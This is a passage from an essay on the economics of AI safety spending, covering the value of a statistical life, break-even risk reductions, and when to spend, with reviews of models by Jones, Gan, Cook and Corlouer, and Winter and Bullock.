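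The model also covers everything society gives up to reduce the risk, whoever pays. The 4% of GDP lost to Covid-19 was mostly forgone business, and very little of it passed through a public safety budget. For AI, the total would include companies' own safety research, the cost of protecting their models, and any income lost because a company released a product later. This is one reason 1% of American GDP, about $300 billion a year, is over 3,000 times the $84 million programme. IFP priced the work of one government office, whereas Jones asked how much a whole society should sacrifice to avoid extinction. Lashkari notes that spending 1% of GDP on safety would have roughly matched everything the United States was investing in AI in 2025.

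Finally, Jones's model does not address when to spend within the period. It assumes that the danger arrives all at once at the end, and that a dollar spent in the first year does as much good as a dollar spent in the ninth. A government that has to recruit staff and build laboratories cannot delay spending as freely. The model also leaves out what people will learn during the period, such as whether the danger is real and which defences work.

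### Is extinction as bad as the sum of the deaths?

In the best published criticism, *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly more but doubts that the value of a statistical life is the right guide. Agencies use it for dangers such as car crashes, which kill a small part of the population, and the citizens who pay for the agencies' rules get most of the benefit. But preventing human extinction protects everyone on Earth, so each country has a reason to let others pay.

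She tests this on asteroids, another threat to the whole planet. The United States has spent about $3 billion, on a generous estimate, on finding asteroids and learning to deflect them. By her rough calculation, this lowered the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population by 0.0012 percentage points. That works out to about $750,000 per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark.

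That is useful evidence of what governments will pay, but weaker evidence of what they should pay. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA, which does not suggest that they place a low value on survival. She offers another explanation, that the public finds it hard to judge whether spending on a very small probability is adequate. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) suggests a third, that people who think humanity may not survive have less reason to make sacrifices for the future, including sacrifices that would help humanity survive.

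There are also reasons to put the value higher. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that humanity recovers from individual deaths because people have children, but it cannot recover from extinction. People might therefore reasonably accept a risk to themselves that they would reject for the species. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives a much lower value, putting the economic cost of human extinction at $487–600 trillion worldwide. The upper figure values each life at $50,000, and the lower one is the world's total wealth. For comparison, valuing the lives of 340 million Americans at $10 million each gives $3,400 trillion for the United States alone.

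### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think the ordinary cost-benefit methods of American agencies already support much more spending on prevention, even if only people alive today count. Some advocates of spending more appeal to the trillions of people who might live in the future if humanity survives. Shulman and Thornley advise against using that argument in politics because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

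"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Based on published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, it puts the combined chance of a catastrophe at about 1.85% over a decade, which gives the average American roughly a 1% chance of dying in one. It estimates that a list of measures against all three dangers would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assumes they would lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

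A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value used by the Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit might not arrive for ten years, Shulman and Thornley discount it at a steep 7% a year. This reduces it to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive in 2025, and that $517 billion alone would cover the cost.

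The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, like Jones's effectiveness figure. The argument for the reduction is that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of a thousand worlds like ours. This seems reasonable for a $400 billion programme that includes vaccines and early detection of new diseases, but it does not tell us much about AI, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost.

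To be justified on its own by the same method, the $10 billion for AI would need to lower the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 over the decade, which looks achievable. That is about $1 billion a year, around 12 times the budget of the equipped CAISI but only a three-hundredth of Jones's 1% of GDP. The two papers broadly agree on the value of a life, so that explains little of the gap. They differ because Shulman and Thornley costed specific measures, while Jones assumed there would always be more measures to fund.

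The expected-loss argument is strongest for pandemics, where it depends least on forecasts. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, so their probability can be estimated from past events. One estimate puts the total cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. The argument also applies to defences against AI-assisted biological attacks, because many of them would work against natural diseases too.

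### Break-even sums

Even if nobody knows how much risk a programme removes, we can calculate how much it would have to remove to be worth its cost. Spending $84 million a year to prevent a $10 billion loss is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the loss by at least 0.84 percentage points. To prevent the death of every American, valued at $10 million per life, the same budget would have to lower the chance by about 1 in 40 million. The table shows the required reductions for other values and for a budget of 1% of GDP.

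| Loss prevented | Value of the loss | Reduction needed for $84 million | Reduction needed for $300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A severe incident | $10 billion | 1 in 119 | Cannot pay |
| A very severe incident | $100 billion | 1 in 1,190 | Cannot pay |
| Death of every American, at Chevalier's $750,000 a life | $255 trillion | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 850 |
| Human extinction, at the midpoint in *The Loss of Control Playbook* | $543.5 trillion | 1 in 6.5 million | 1 in 1,800 |
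| Death of every American, at $10 million a life | $3,400 trillion | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 11,000 |

The dispute over how to value extinction hardly matters for the small programme. Even at Chevalier's figure, anyone who takes the danger seriously would probably expect a national testing centre to lower the risk by more than 1 in 3 million. But this test is too easy to pass, because nobody can tell a reduction of 1 in 3 million from one of 1 in 300 million, and the supporters of almost any project could claim the larger reduction.

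The first two rows set a test that is harder to pass but easier to check. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an AI-related incident that does $10 billion of damage. The equipped CAISI would then have to prevent about one in twelve of these incidents to pay for itself. Experts could debate whether it would, using evidence such as how often testers find a flaw that the company missed and how often the company then fixes it.

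The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. At $10 million a life, 50 deaths are a loss of $500 million, far below the $100 billion threshold. For a loss of that size, spending $84 million would be justified only if it cut the chance of the event by at least about 17 percentage points. A government therefore cannot use the forecast to determine which row of the table it is in.

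Cybercrime is a firmer starting point because losses are already large. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. The experts' median forecast for 2031 is $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. An $84 million programme would pay for itself if it prevented losses equal to 0.4% of the 2025 total. A testing centre might not achieve this, since many frauds require no frontier model, but spending on stronger defences might.

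### The next dollar and the total

The break-even calculations are a good reason to increase today's small budgets, but a much weaker guide to how large the total should be, because the first $84 million would presumably fund more useful tests than the last $84 million of a $300 billion budget. At $10 million a life, spending $300 billion a year for ten years, or $3 trillion in total, is worthwhile only if it removes at least about 9% of a 1% extinction risk. Nobody has described a programme of that size or shown that one would work.

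The justified budget therefore depends mainly on how quickly returns fall as spending grows, and Jones's paper contains two quite different answers. Suppose society already spends $1 billion a year on reducing a 1% extinction risk, and a government adds $84 million a year for a decade. If responsiveness is 0.01, as in his example, the risk falls by about 1 in 120,000, which is worth 33 times the cost. On his baseline curve, the risk falls by only about 1 in 11 million, and each dollar buys around 40 cents of benefit.

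In the example, the first few billion dollars achieve a great deal and later money achieves very little, whereas in the baseline the first dollar is barely more effective than the trillionth. The example seems more realistic for such a young field, in which testers have yet to carry out some fairly cheap work, but that is also a judgement. Jones told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that he could not give an exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". The evidence that spending should be much higher than it is now is much better than the evidence for 1% of GDP.

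Returns may not fall smoothly, either. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) describes a Stackelberg game, in which a defender moves first and an attacker responds. The defender pays for the ability to find weaknesses in an AI system and the ability to repair the damage after a break-in. The attacker sees this and decides how hard to look for a way in. The attacker gets nothing if the defender finds the weakness first, but otherwise profits from the break-in until the defender repairs it.

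The attacker gives up once the rate of discovery multiplied by the rate of repair reaches a threshold. The threshold is higher if a break-in is more valuable or the attacker searches more efficiently, and lower if searching costs more. Below it, the chance of a break-in is 1 minus the square root of the ratio of the product to the threshold. In the main example, both rates start at 1 and the threshold is 4, so the chance is 50%. Doubling only the rate of discovery cuts the chance to 29%. Doubling both rates raises the product to 4, so the attacks stop.

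Suppose the prize is 25 times as valuable, as the weights of a frontier model might be to a foreign state. The threshold rises to 100, and the chance of a break-in starts at 90%. Doubling the rate of discovery lowers it only to 86%, and doubling both rates lowers it to 80%. A small budget that works well against ordinary criminals can therefore do little against a determined state. Under the model's assumptions, though, even a small amount of spending reduces the chance of a break-in, and the first improvements reduce it the most.

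Reaching the threshold is not always worth the cost. With the model's illustrative numbers, if both abilities are expensive enough, the defender does best to buy no more of either and accept the losses. A government cannot use those numbers to find its own threshold. Still, the model suggests that governments should work out which attackers they need to stop before setting a budget for protecting model weights. It also supports FAS's warning against hosting weights in a facility that is not secure enough.

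## Why money spent early can achieve more

In Jones's model, a dollar spent on safety in the first year achieves no more than a dollar spent in the ninth. In practice the timing matters a good deal, because research can stay useful for years, some tasks can't start until others are finished, and new staff and buildings contribute little for months after a government starts paying for them.

Suppose AI carries a 1% risk of catastrophe in each of the next five years, and a piece of research would, once finished, cut that risk by a fifth. Finishing it today would remove about one percentage point of risk over the five years, while finishing it at the start of year five would remove 0.2 points. The gap is smaller if most of the danger comes in year five, because research finished in year four would then do nearly as much good as research finished today.

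### The first arguments about timing

In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord described the trade-off between early and late work in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. At the time, he expected most of the danger from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. He wrote about people's working time, but the argument applies to money too. Work done long before a threat arrives suffers from what he calls "nearsightedness". People cannot yet see what will help, so they may study the wrong danger or solve a problem that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought specialised research done that early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

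Other work gains from an early start. A change of direction helps more the sooner it happens, and so does training, because people can use it for the rest of their careers. Recruitment can help even more, since recruits bring in others. Ord suggested that one early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work. He advised building up people, skills and flexible resources first and leaving most specialised research for later, except research that shows whether a danger is real.

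For a government, that would mean funding staff and institutions before particular tests or defences. But Ord's schedule depended on having decades. If only a few years remain, recruitment has less time to produce results and researchers can see the danger more clearly, so specialised work should start sooner. In his later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty should shape the whole portfolio of work.

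In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt used the same uncertainty to argue for more specialised work early on. If advanced AI comes soon, few people will have had time to work on its dangers, so each extra researcher makes a larger difference. He assumed that the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of the total work. Going from 10 researchers to 20 would then help as much as going from 100 to 200.

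He compared preparing for AI that arrives within 20 years with preparing for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. The median estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that current work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra work on late arrival.

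In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work done now attracts more work later. Under that assumption, extra work on the late problem came out about 1.5 times as valuable as extra work on the early one. He expected the true value to lie between the two models' results. The inputs are guesses by a handful of people, and the results depend heavily on them. One colleague thought the late problem would receive only 1.4 times as much work, which would lower the first model's answer from 3.3 to about 0.5. The reasoning is more reliable than the numbers, because people in 2040 can still prepare for AI that arrives in 2050 but not for AI that arrived in 2030.

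Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled charitable funders who could either spend their capital on safety research and on influence over AI developers, or save it and earn a return. They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. The highest rate applied if advanced AI was likely to arrive by about 2030 and would be hard to make safe. Actual spending at the time was at most 3% a year.

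Cook and Corlouer also tried giving the funders a clear warning shortly before advanced AI arrived. This raised the best rate of spending beforehand, though one might expect it to favour saving. Their funders had a better reason to save than a government has, because the capital in their main case grew by 20% a year at first and 8.5% a year later on, whereas a government that postpones spending saves only the interest on its debt.

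### Gan's model of safety research

Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines the timing of safety research at a single AI company. At the start, the company devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, which makes models more powerful, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. The scenario begins when AI can automate coding and ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms the best human experts. The company's computing power doubles every six months during this period.

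The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, the chance that it happens in a given month if it has not happened already, is

λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger from running models at the current level of capability for a month, and it rises with capability. The term k × speed is the danger from training a more capable model, so it depends on how quickly capability is growing. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard in every later month.

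With 5% of compute used for safety, S grows by 0.086 a month, so the hazard at any given capability and speed halves about every eight months. Half of this learning comes from studying models the company already runs, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety, so raising that share from 5% to 14.8% speeds up learning by only 36%.

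The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the 18 months. If the company never changes its shares, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75%.

Extra compute for safety has to be taken from another use, and in the results below it is taken from serving customers. Gan caps the customers' loss at 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The table shows how much different schedules lower the risk under that cap.

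| Share of compute for safety | Probability of catastrophe | Fall in total hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout (no extra safety) | 75.0% | None |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% | 38% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% | 47% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51.0% | 49% |

At the same cost to customers, the constant share lowers the probability by 17 percentage points and the most front-loaded schedule by 24. A simple schedule that switches the share only once achieves most of this gain. Timing matters less when the cap on customers' losses is looser. Front-loading's advantage over a constant share falls to 4.9 points if customers can lose three times as much, and to 1.2 points if they can lose six times as much.

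"Early" covers most of the 18 months because progress starts slowly and then accelerates. At full speed, the last three months account for half of the capability growth and three-quarters of the danger. By Gan's formulas, the single switch comes after about 12 months, so the company does most of its extra safety research in the first year and cuts back before the most dangerous period. This works because safety knowledge is permanent in the model.

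Knowledge gained early protects more months, but that explains only part of the result. After a year at full speed, about 88% of the danger still lies ahead, so knowledge gained on the first day protects only slightly more than knowledge gained a year later. Customers' losses from diverted compute grow much more over that year. By the end of it, the company has four times as much compute and better models, so customers lose nearly three times as much when it takes a given share of compute away from them.

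That larger amount of compute produces no extra knowledge, because learning in the model depends on safety's share of the total and not on the amount. Gan points out that if the part of safety research that uses compute grew with the square root of the company's stock of compute, the growth in compute would no longer favour an early start. Waiting would also look better if stronger models made safety research more productive. In the baseline, productivity would have to more than triple over the 18 months to outweigh the reasons for starting early.

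Uncertainty about how well safety research works is a weak reason to delay a commitment. Gan tested 13 versions of the technology. In the ten where safety work does not also make models more capable, a constant share chosen in advance came within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant share chosen with full knowledge. Where it does, not knowing this in advance made the result up to 5.9 points worse.

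These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. The 75% starting risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the rate of learning to match the group's judgement that a more cautious approach would lower the risk to 40%. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the front-loaded schedule lowers it to 14%. Total hazard falls by 49% in both cases, so the argument for spending early does not depend on the 75% being accurate.

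The result applies to a public budget only by analogy, and the analogy is loose in places. In the best schedule, safety's share jumps from 5% to more than a third on the first day. A company can move chips between tasks almost at once, but a government cannot expand a testing centre sevenfold in a day. The baseline also assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date, whereas public testers have to keep renewing their tests as models improve. Finally, there is no obvious reason why a year's delay would make public research three times as expensive, and the falling price of AI would tend to make it cheaper.

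The analogy is strongest for research that stays useful as models change, such as better ways to monitor or control them. A government would want that knowledge before the dangerous period begins, but it has less reason to buy a test early if the test will soon be obsolete.

### Work that money cannot hurry

Some work has to happen in a fixed order. Ord's example is a skyscraper, whose builders cannot start a floor before they have finished the one below. Similarly, researchers have to understand a dangerous AI ability before they can design a test for it, and they have to try out the test before officials can write a standard around it. If each stage takes nine months, the standard takes more than two years, and even ten times the money would not produce it in six months.

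Ord was less sure of this argument than of his others. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, which is short compared with the decades he had in mind but long compared with the 18 months in Gan's scenario.

Hiring causes some of the clearest delays. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) describes seven possible crises in which the US government might need outside AI experts within days or weeks. In one, power companies suspect that a foreign state has planted a backdoor in the AI that defends the electricity grid. Switching the AI off would disrupt the grid, so specialists have to look for the backdoor while the AI keeps running. The table compares how soon experts might be needed with the usual waiting times, most from the same source. The last row is FAS's estimate for its secure data centre.

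| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Getting experts to work in a crisis | Days or weeks |
| Hiring through the faster federal routes | Three to six months |
| Secret clearance | Several months |
| Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence | Six months to more than a year |
| Choosing a contractor under ordinary rules | Sometimes up to two years |
| Setting up a standby contract | Several months or more |
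| Placing an order under an existing standby contract | Weeks, or up to two months |
| Bringing a secure data centre to full capacity | More than 18 months |

The clearance times are rough estimates. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found the official data too unreliable to determine how many agencies meet their targets. Still, if clearance follows hiring, a government that began recruiting on the first day of Gan's scenario would have its first fully cleared experts between month 9 and month 18, or later.

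Some of these delays come from the law, so a larger budget would not remove them. One hiring route lets universities and non-profits lend staff to the government but excludes companies, which employ many of the relevant experts. Another can bring in company staff but bars them from doing the work of regular employees. Conflict-of-interest rules may require people to sell shares in their employer even for a job that lasts a few weeks. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* lists similar obstacles, including pay caps, slow hiring and rules on selling shares. Changing such rules would cost little, but it has to happen before a crisis to be of much use.

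The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends that the government set up a reserve corps of experts, vetted in advance, trained together and called up when needed, rather than keep hundreds of specialists permanently on its payroll. Salaries that could compete with industry's would cost too much, and the most current knowledge tends to stay with people who work on the newest models. The Institute also suggests standby contracts, which FEMA, the US disaster agency, has long used for emergency supplies and services. Money spent early on such arrangements buys the right to call on people quickly, and most of the cost of their labour comes later, if at all.

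However, a reserve might not be available when the government needs it. Under the present lending scheme, a university can recall its expert at any time, and it is most likely to do so in a crisis. As CNAS points out, expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies. If one of them lost control of a model, it would need the same experts as the government. The government therefore needs some permanent staff, if only to judge advice from outsiders who may have a stake in the outcome.

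The value of being ready a year sooner depends on how much readiness would reduce the damage. In the earlier example, there is a 10% chance each year of an incident that does $10 billion of damage. If the $84 million CAISI could reduce that damage by 20%, each year of having it would be worth $200 million, and waiting would lose more than it saved. If it could reduce the damage by only 5%, each year would be worth $50 million, and the government would save money by waiting.

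### Choices that are hard to undo

Early spending can also shape decisions that are expensive to change later, in buildings as well as in software. A company that knows the security standard before it builds a data centre can design for it rather than risk having to rebuild. Winter and Bullock want the US government to write detailed voluntary standards for the whole frontier AI supply chain as soon as possible, and to favour companies that follow them when it awards grants and contracts.

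The theft of model weights is even harder to undo, because once a foreign state has a copy, it can't be recovered, however much is spent later. Money that prevents a theft this year therefore preserves options for every later year, including delaying a release until defences are ready.

Early mistakes can last as well. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a system whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, legislators would have had to pass another one to change the threshold. Winter and Bullock also cite a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers soon made largely obsolete.

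These examples count against rigid rules but not against early spending on people. An agency with expert staff and the power to update a definition could have changed the $100 million threshold much faster than a legislature.

### Money as almost no object

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock take the case for building capacity early about as far as it can go. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

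- AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and could do so within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how society should handle them.
- Their military uses will force governments to oversee them to some degree.
- Governments will need years to build the ability to do this well.

If all four are true, governments should start building now and focus on measures that would help in many futures. Winter and Bullock's list includes reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, secure ways to share information, model testing, and more expert staff than the current rules require. Governments should hold off on heavy regulation until they know what it needs to achieve.

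The proposal is radical because of its budget. Winter and Bullock want governments to put an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" into this preparation. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being a waste, a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost a thousand times over.

That claim leaves out the size of the benefit. Suppose a $1 billion programme has a 5% chance of working, and success would lower every American's chance of dying by 1 in 1,000. Valuing each life at $10 million, the expected benefit is $170 billion. If the reduction were only 1 in a million, the expected benefit would be $170 million, which is less than the programme's cost.

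Even when the claim holds, it does not tell a government which project to choose or when to fund it. Suppose another $1 billion programme has a 50% chance of producing the larger benefit. Both programmes pass the test, but a government that can run only one should choose the one with better odds. Waiting can also improve the odds. A project with a 5% chance of success this year might have a 20% chance next year, once researchers understand the problem better. Governments cannot avoid these choices by funding everything, because a specialist who spends a year on a project that will probably fail is not available for other work.

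Winter and Bullock limit their claim to realistic measures that seem likely to do more good than harm. They also accept that most of the preparation would be redundant if AI progress stalled. Their argument is a good answer to people who want proof of success before spending anything, but it cannot be used to set a budget.

Their replies to other objections are mostly stronger. Some libertarians fear that a government with more capacity will find reasons to use it. The reply is that elected officials should supervise the agencies, and that most of the proposed measures gather information or expertise and give little power to restrict companies. An unprepared government might do more damage, because it would have to write rules in a hurry after a scare. They tell people who want strict licensing now that governments have a poor record of predicting technology and that bad rules are hard to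 remove. They add that supporters of stricter rules should back capacity-building anyway, because it is much more likely to become policy soon.

Some critics would leave oversight to private bodies. Winter and Bullock respond that the best-known such plans, one by Dean Ball and another by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, still need a competent government office to license and supervise those bodies. Others worry that flexible agencies would escape democratic control. Winter and Bullock reply that an unprepared government is more likely to end up with something worse, such as a rushed national project to take over AI development.

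The plan's proponents find one objection hardest to answer: a government could use its new capacity to entrench itself or punish opponents. They admit that they have no full solution. For this reason, they leave broader emergency powers off their list and suggest that officials should use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. Leaving out those powers makes the plan safer but less useful in a fast-moving crisis, when a well-staffed agency might understand the danger but lack the authority to stop it.

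A commenter on Bullock's shorter version of the argument likes that it separates building the capacity to act from deciding when to use it, but considers the decision the harder problem. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a particular condition is met. Someone still has to choose the condition, and testers must be able to tell when a model has met it.

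## Why waiting can be the better use of money

A government that waits a year before paying for AI security still has the money, and it may know much better how to spend it. The drawback is any harm that happens in the meantime. Economists who study factories, forests and the climate have worked out fairly precisely when waiting is worth that harm.

### The value of keeping a choice open

The standard example comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, a firm that builds now can expect sales worth $2,200 in today's money, for a profit of $600. By ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the firm should build now.

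The firm does better if it waits a year and builds only if the price rises. *Financial Engineering in Energy Markets*, which reworks the example, values this plan at $773, so the option to wait is worth $173. Waiting costs the firm $200 in lost sales, but saves about $145 by paying for the factory a year later and about $227 by not building a factory that would lose money. A firm that builds today gives up the option to wait, so the option's value should be counted as a cost of building.

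Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, had already found the same effect in decisions about nature. An owner can preserve a piece of land or develop it, and development is permanent. In the simplest version, which Fisher (1997) sets out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, the owner learns next year what each use is worth. The option value of leaving the land alone until then is

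E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

where D and P are next year's benefits from development and preservation, and E means the expected value. The left-hand term describes an owner who chooses after learning the facts, and the right-hand term an owner who has to choose on averages. If D is 0 or 10 with equal chances and P is always 4, the informed owner gets 7 on average and the other gets 5, so the option is worth 2. It can never be worth less than zero.

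Fisher shows that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. He also concludes that postponing a decision has option value only if the decision maker learns something by waiting. A government that delays a testing centre by a year and learns nothing in that time gains only the interest on its money.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whatever anyone decides, as Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value*. Some information about AI does arrive this way, such as next year's price of computing, which a government will learn even if it does nothing. But withholding the money to develop a test for hidden backdoors won't show whether the test is reliable. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, makes a similar distinction for projects that take time to finish. Uncertainty about the price of labour and materials is a reason to wait, but uncertainty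 about how much work a project will take goes away only as the work proceeds, which is a reason to start, at least with a small first stage.

### When the harm is permanent

The same argument can favour acting early. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes two kinds of irreversibility with opposite effects. Society cannot recover money sunk into a policy, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis overstates the value of acting now. But some damage, such as the extinction of a species, is also permanent, which leads the same analysis to understate that value. Both effects are larger when there is more uncertainty and when it will be resolved sooner. Whether uncertainty is a reason to wait therefore depends on which effect is larger.

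In environmental policy, the sunk costs of acting early often matter more than the irreversible damage from waiting, according to Sims's *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*. This may not be true of AI security. Climate policy requires very large investments, while one more year of emissions adds only a little to a stock built up over many decades. In AI security, a testing budget is small compared with the losses at stake, and a single theft gives the thief all of a model's weights at once.

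Suppose a $100 million facility has a 50% chance of preventing $300 million of losses and a 50% chance of being useless, and next year's research will show which. If the government builds now, its expected gain is $50 million. If it waits and builds only if the facility would work, its expected gain is $100 million, minus half of the first-year losses the facility would have prevented. Waiting is therefore better if less than $100 million of the $300 million in losses would occur in the first year. If more than that would, the government should build now, despite the even chance of wasting the money.

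Irreversible harm does not justify unlimited spending. Pindyck accepts that an unknown tipping point is a reason for earlier and stronger climate action, but asks how much stronger it should be, such as whether countries should cut their emissions to 1930 levels. The precautionary argument alone can't determine the right size of those cuts or of an AI security budget.

### Tests and influence go out of date

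Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that AI is advancing faster than many of the methods for evaluating it, and that widely used tests have error rates of up to 42%. A government that bought a large collection of tests today would get some that are faulty and many that will soon be too easy. If its tests last 18 months and it expects the main danger in three years, it will have to replace the whole collection twice by then.

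Knowledge seems to keep its value longer than tests do. In their model of charitable spending, Cook and Corlouer assume that safety research loses about 3% of its value each year, though they would not be surprised by anything from 1% to 20%. At 20%, half the value is gone in three and a half years. They expect influence over AI developers to fade much faster, at 25% a year, because the companies funders influence may fall behind. This suggests governments should not pay for friendly relations with today's leading companies long before they need them. A legal right to test any frontier model would keep its value better because it would apply whichever company was ahead.

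### Cheaper computing

Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline, of 5- to 10-fold a year. At the 13-fold rate, a job that needs $10 million of AI use today would cost about $770,000 in a year.

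The price of a given level of AI capability falls fastest soon after AI first reaches that level. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. The first three months of waiting would therefore save the most, about two-thirds of the bill. But those may also be the months when testing is most needed, because a tester that waits for the price to drop may start after the public has already been using the model for three months.

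Testers also have to run the particular model they are assessing, because a cheaper model with the same benchmark score might have different weaknesses. Some costs at the frontier are also rising. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training leading models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Falling prices help more with tasks other than running the newest model, such as retesting older models, marking answers and reading long records of what a model did.

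Even there, the saving may be smaller than 13-fold. One commenter on Roodman and Bye's article expects the full cost of useful work to fall much more slowly, because it also includes retries, checks and a person who approves the result. Another wonders how much of the price decline comes from AI companies selling at a loss, in which case some of it could reverse.

Computing makes up about 7% of IFP's budget for an equipped CAISI, so even free computing would save the centre little.

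### Saving money for AI labour

Falling prices would matter far more if AI could replace the staff. IFP's estimate works out at about $350,000 a year per person. If AI could do a specialist's work for $35,000 a year three years from now, each dollar saved until then would buy ten times as much labour. It might then make sense to save a large part of the research budget for later, especially for work that many AI agents could do in parallel, such as searching public software for flaws.

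AI cannot yet replace these specialists. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of six leading models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee when tested on real tasks from its own staff. A month earlier, Epoch AI had concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research. This could change quickly, and a lot of AI labour would then be available, since the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

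AI that can do most security research can probably also speed up the development of dangerous models. Gan's 18-month scenario begins when AI can automate coding, so a government that saved all its money for that moment would have to do a great deal in a short time. It would need several things that take time to arrange: people who could judge the AI's work, secure computers to run it on, and a contract that guaranteed access to computing power even when AI companies wanted it for themselves.

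Some work also depends on relationships that AI labour cannot create on demand. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building a strong AI safety community in China. This would be useful mainly if advanced AI arrives late, but it would probably take so long that people have to start early anyway. The best candidates for delay are tasks that are easy to describe and check. Research into how to check AI's work is a poor candidate, because a government needs the results before it can rely on that work.

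### How fast a fund should spend

In the model by Cook and Corlouer, research spending has diminishing returns, so doubling a year's spending raises that year's progress by only 23%. A fund that spreads a sum evenly over two years therefore gets about 62% more research than one that spends it all in one year, before allowing for depreciation. This counts equally against spending everything at once now and saving it all to spend at once later.

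The chance that advanced AI goes well follows an S-shaped curve as preparation improves. It barely changes when preparation is very poor, rises steeply in the middle, and levels off when preparation is good. The table shows the average share of its capital that the fund should spend each year from 2022 to 2030, or a range where the text gives slightly different figures for the same case.

| Difficulty of making AI safe | Advanced AI likely by about 2030 | By about 2040 | By about 2050 |
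|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The bottom row contains the best case for saving. If the problem is hard and there is plenty of time, early money makes little difference because preparation is still on the flat part of the curve, so the fund should build up its capital until it can afford the steep part. If advanced AI is coming soon, there is no time to build up capital, and the difficulty of the problem becomes a reason to spend quickly. After four more years of rapid AI progress, the 2030 column looks more relevant than it did when Cook and Corlouer published the model.

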